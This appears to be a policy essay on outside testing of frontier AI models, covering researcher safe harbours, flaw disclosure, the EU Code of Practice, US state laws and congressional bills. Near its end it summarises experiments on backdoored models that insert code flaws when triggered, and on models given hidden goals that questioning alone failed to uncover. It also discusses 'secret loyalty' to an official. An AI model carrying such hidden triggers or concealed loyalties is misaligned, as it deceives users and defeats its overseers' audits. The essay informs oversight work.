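*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. The comparison covers what access each company gave researchers, whether it paid rewards for reported flaws, whether it promised not to punish good-faith testers, and whether it explained how it enforced its rules. The paper also draws on its authors' experience as testers and on informal conversations with colleagues.

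Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a later summary by some of the same researchers, reports that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Some had a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue good-faith testers, but it generally covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. It did not protect a researcher who got a model to ignore its refusals or write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies.

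"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. It does name the artist Reid Southen, who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing it cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so the only case readers can check comes from someone who was asking for protection.

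The conversations also left out anyone who was too worried to start their research, a weakness acknowledged in the paper. They show that some testers fear retaliation, but not how much testing the terms have prevented. OpenAI, for one, often enforced its rules loosely.

Fear of getting into trouble can also lead researchers to narrow what they study, even when nobody has limited their scope. Many tested Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers, where nobody could close their account. Others chose milder attacks than they thought the subject warranted.

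### Two promises and their limits

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from civil lawsuits. In the United States, a company would promise not to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids getting round technical protections. The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid their work.

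The technical promise would keep researchers' accounts open. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, much as the University of Michigan did for studies of Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could set up an appeals process, explain its decisions and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to test only the agreed systems, avoid damaging anything, and stop and report if they came across private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

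These promises would not stop a public prosecutor from bringing charges. Creating certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, and a company cannot waive that law. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw this policy, and it may not cover all AI testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a 2024 workshop that laws needed to mention other risks explicitly, such as discrimination and harmful answers.

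### Reporting flaws in software and in AI

Software companies and security researchers have largely settled such matters through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software company. The company prepares a fix, and the two sides agree when to publish, often 90 days after the report. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. The published flaw usually gets an identifying number so customers can check whether they have the fix. The deadline prevents a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. SDC's report on VM/370, by contrast, was still proprietary after 20 years.

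AI researchers had no comparable routine. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, told the 2024 workshop that his procedure for AI flaws was essentially to write a paper and post it online. He also said it was hard to know whom to tell, because a flaw in a model that other companies have built into their products affects those companies as well as the developer.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a different group of co-authors, addresses this problem. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the people who report them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that protect researchers and accept reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including rival developers, because a jailbreak that works on one company's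 model often works on others.

These proposals adapt the software system sensibly, but a publication deadline suits AI less well. A programmer can often correct a faulty routine within 90 days, whereas a universal jailbreak may still partly work after that time despite further training, and publishing it then would help attackers. But if researchers had to wait for a complete repair, they might never be able to publish. As a compromise, they could publish what the jailbreak could do and how the company responded, but leave out the exact prompts.

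People also disagree more often about whether an AI model has a flaw at all. Few would defend a program that reveals passwords, but a developer may think an answer is correct when a researcher calls it biased. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme that includes a process for adjudicating such disputes. The existing system for handling software flaws can deal with many other flaws in AI systems. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon, said that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

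### What companies changed and why they hesitate

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that March asking other companies to offer similar protection.

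Other changes were narrower. Anthropic began paying invited researchers for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Google opened a reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and harmful content. HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a voluntary standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Rewards encourage people to report flaws a company wants to hear about, but they don't protect someone who, like Southen, studies a subject the company would rather avoid.

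Companies worry that broad protection would shelter misuse. Suppose a developer's filters flag 1,000 accounts in a month for seeking dangerous biological information, and 20 belong to researchers. If the developer spares everyone who claims to be doing research, the other 980 can make the same claim. The developer often can't identify the researchers by their prompts, because a good tester imitates an attacker.

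Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or an independent reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken the conditions for protection and could still be sued. This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because by the time anyone reviews the case, the model may already have given a dangerous answer to someone who would misuse it.

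Approval in advance deals with this problem better. The company would exempt only the accounts on a list, and the institution that approved them would be responsible for any misuse. OpenAI has already switched off bans for UK AISI's testers, so it can make such exceptions. But advance approval would make testing harder for people without an institution, so it makes most sense for tests involving biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a single answer could do great harm. For tests of bias or plagiarism, a company could leave accounts open and review complaints later at much less risk.

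### The European Code of Practice

A safe harbour lets outsiders test a model but does not require a company to arrange any tests. European rules go further, although the binding part requires less than the voluntary part.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but they may do this themselves, since the Act refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. The Code does not bind companies or courts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, but the European Commission has indicated that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories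 follow it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators.

Under that chapter, qualified outsiders must evaluate a model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early for evaluators and finds nobody suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

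The exception for similar models should rarely apply to a new flagship, because a model that scores higher than its predecessors on dangerous abilities does not qualify. But the company itself makes the initial comparison. The exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator may be more important in practice. Evaluators need expertise in the particular danger, experience of testing models and good security, and few organisations have all three. A company could search in good faith and find that all of them were busy.

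On the five questions, the Code gives outsiders more than most of the private contracts whose terms are public, but the developer keeps several important powers:

1. The developer appoints the evaluators, which leaves it free to prefer agreeable ones.
2. The Code names four dangers that every signatory must assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control, so the developer does not have full control of the scope.
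3. Evaluators must get adequate access and time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. After release, some outsiders must also get free access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
4. A company normally cannot delay publication by these later evaluators for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. It also may not retaliate against them legally or technically if they follow certain rules.
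5. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office. The Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines.

The ban on retaliation is effectively a safe harbour, and its time limit is shorter than the 90 days common for software. But the ban protects only evaluators whose applications the company has accepted, not people who test the model without asking. The time limit belongs to the rules for testing after release, so it may not help an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement who finds something alarming before release.

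### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

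The law does not set a minimum amount of outside evaluation. A company that gave one evaluator three days with a model can comply by accurately describing that arrangement. The company can still choose and pay the evaluators, limit their access, approve what they publish and decide whether its own repairs are good enough.

SB 53 does make it risky to misdescribe the arrangements. A developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million. When Honeywell announced that the Air Force had "certified" Multics, the testers could reply only with a message on the company's console. California's attorney general could now take action over a similar claim about a frontier model's catastrophic risks. For any company above the threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual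 revenue, so the publicity may deter companies more than the money.

The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a danger. This could help members of an internal red team whose managers ignore them. It does much less for an outside evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because that evaluator is not an employee.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It sets up an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also leaves the choice and terms of outside evaluation to the company. Illinois has also enacted a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

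An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, across the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The successful laws therefore make it harder for companies to quietly abandon good practices, but do less to create new ones. California still has many details to settle, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

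### Two promises from autumn 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta and the US government did not. The promise leaves all five questions open. A signatory could use no outside testers and still claim to have kept the promise, on the grounds that outside testing had not yet been appropriate.

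An American accord is more specific. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and the White House signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord is still not binding.

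*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. They are therefore due to hire auditors before they have settled at least some of the standards an auditor might check. They will also choose the auditors, so a firm that wants the work has reason to seem easy to deal with while the companies are deciding what the job involves.

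### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals would have required outside evaluation, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious. The table adds a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | When the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
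| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Only if it poses an imminent risk of very serious harm |

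The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Ware task force's standard. Its evaluators would work for the government and test models against the government's safety rules, and the Commerce Secretary would judge whether a model was safe enough to release. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them to the public. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in internal use at the time, so a test limited to products on sale could have missed it.

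The draft could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Two Democrats and a Republican are sponsoring it. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have made the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

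Hashim and colleagues think delay is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from July to November 2026. At that pace, several generations of models could come out before the measures begin, though evaluators need time to recruit staff and write standards.

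The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required yearly independent audits of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would also have overridden some state laws, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

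Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest bar for government action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. OpenAI already applies the same condition to its outside assessors.

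Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found it on the first day of a four-week assessment could therefore wait about a month before telling the government.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had been advocating since June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. A high threshold protects companies from officials who want to block a model for political reasons. But test results seldom show that a disaster is imminent, so the government might rarely be able to act on what evaluators found.

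### Private auditors or government evaluators

The bills differ partly on whether private organisations or officials should do the testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, but either kind of tester could be called "independent". One of the groups, FAR.AI, tests models itself and might gain work from such a law.

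Supporters of private auditors want the government to set the results that developers must achieve and to license organisations to check whether they do. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this a "regulatory market", because the licensed organisations compete for developers' business. These organisations could pay staff more than the government does and expand faster when new models arrive. They might also develop better tests, since a cheaper or more accurate method would help them win customers.

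LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose their own auditors. Ross Anderson had made the same complaint about the laboratories that vendors pay under the Common Criteria. LawAI proposes requiring liability insurance instead. An insurer has to pay for the harm a model causes, so it loses money if it believes a flattering assessment.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. An insurer covering all of it would pay $10 million a year on average. If a lenient auditor put the chance at 0.1 percent, the insurer might charge only about $1 million a year and lose $9 million a year on average. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to hire a stricter auditor.

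This incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If the same model could cause $100 billion in damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would have little financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Insurers also learn from past claims, and few exist for the dangers that frontier evaluators worry about most. Insurance is therefore more promising for costly but limited accidents, such as an agent damaging a customer's systems.

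Others want officials inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" there, though the MONITOR Act would leave verification to outside organisations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes resident examiners like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons production.

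A resident examiner could see decisions as the company made them, instead of receiving a finished model two weeks before launch. The developer could not replace the examiner with a more lenient one. But officials who spend years in one company may come to share its assumptions, and those who hope to work there later have a reason to be lenient. Officials can also be slow, a complaint vendors made about the Orange Book's evaluators.

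Both sides depend on tests that can support a firm conclusion. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in a blueprint for federal rules relied on methods that "do not yet exist". That is a good reason not to treat an audit as a guarantee, but a weaker reason to wait, because evaluators are already using existing methods to find serious flaws.

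### Who would look for loyalty to the president

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, object to government evaluators for a different reason. They worry about secret loyalty, in which someone trains a model to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without its users knowing. A model secretly loyal to an official might omit evidence against that official from an intelligence summary, or always list the official's preferred policy first when staff ask for options.

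CAISI and the NSA have good reason to look for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign government. But both belong to the executive branch, and Dillingham and colleagues argue that neither has an incentive to look for loyalty to the executive itself. The executive also has power over the developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Even without an improper order, a company might bias its model in the hope of a contract or a quicker approval. If a bill like the MONITOR Act required the government's permission for every release, companies would have even more reason to please it.

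Dillingham and colleagues present evidence that this could happen and would be difficult to detect, but they do not present a case in which it has happened. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions did not.

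They exaggerate when they write that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models is inside the executive branch, since METR and Apollo are private and UK AISI is part of the British government. But evaluators like these have seldom had the access that the successful auditors needed, and a British agency might hesitate to investigate whether an American model favoured the president.

They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, either in an existing office or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. It would have a legal right to test models that the government uses, and would publish its results where possible. GAO offers some precedent, since it works for Congress and published damaging figures about the Pentagon's networks and weapons that the Pentagon had less reason to publicise. But Congress can also defund its own advisers, as it did with the original Office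 of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a majority from the president's party might not want to know what the team finds.

In the meantime, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial models that officials already use. Those researchers could begin without a new law, but most could only ask the models questions, which is the method that failed in the experiment. The developer could also close their accounts unless they had a safe harbour.
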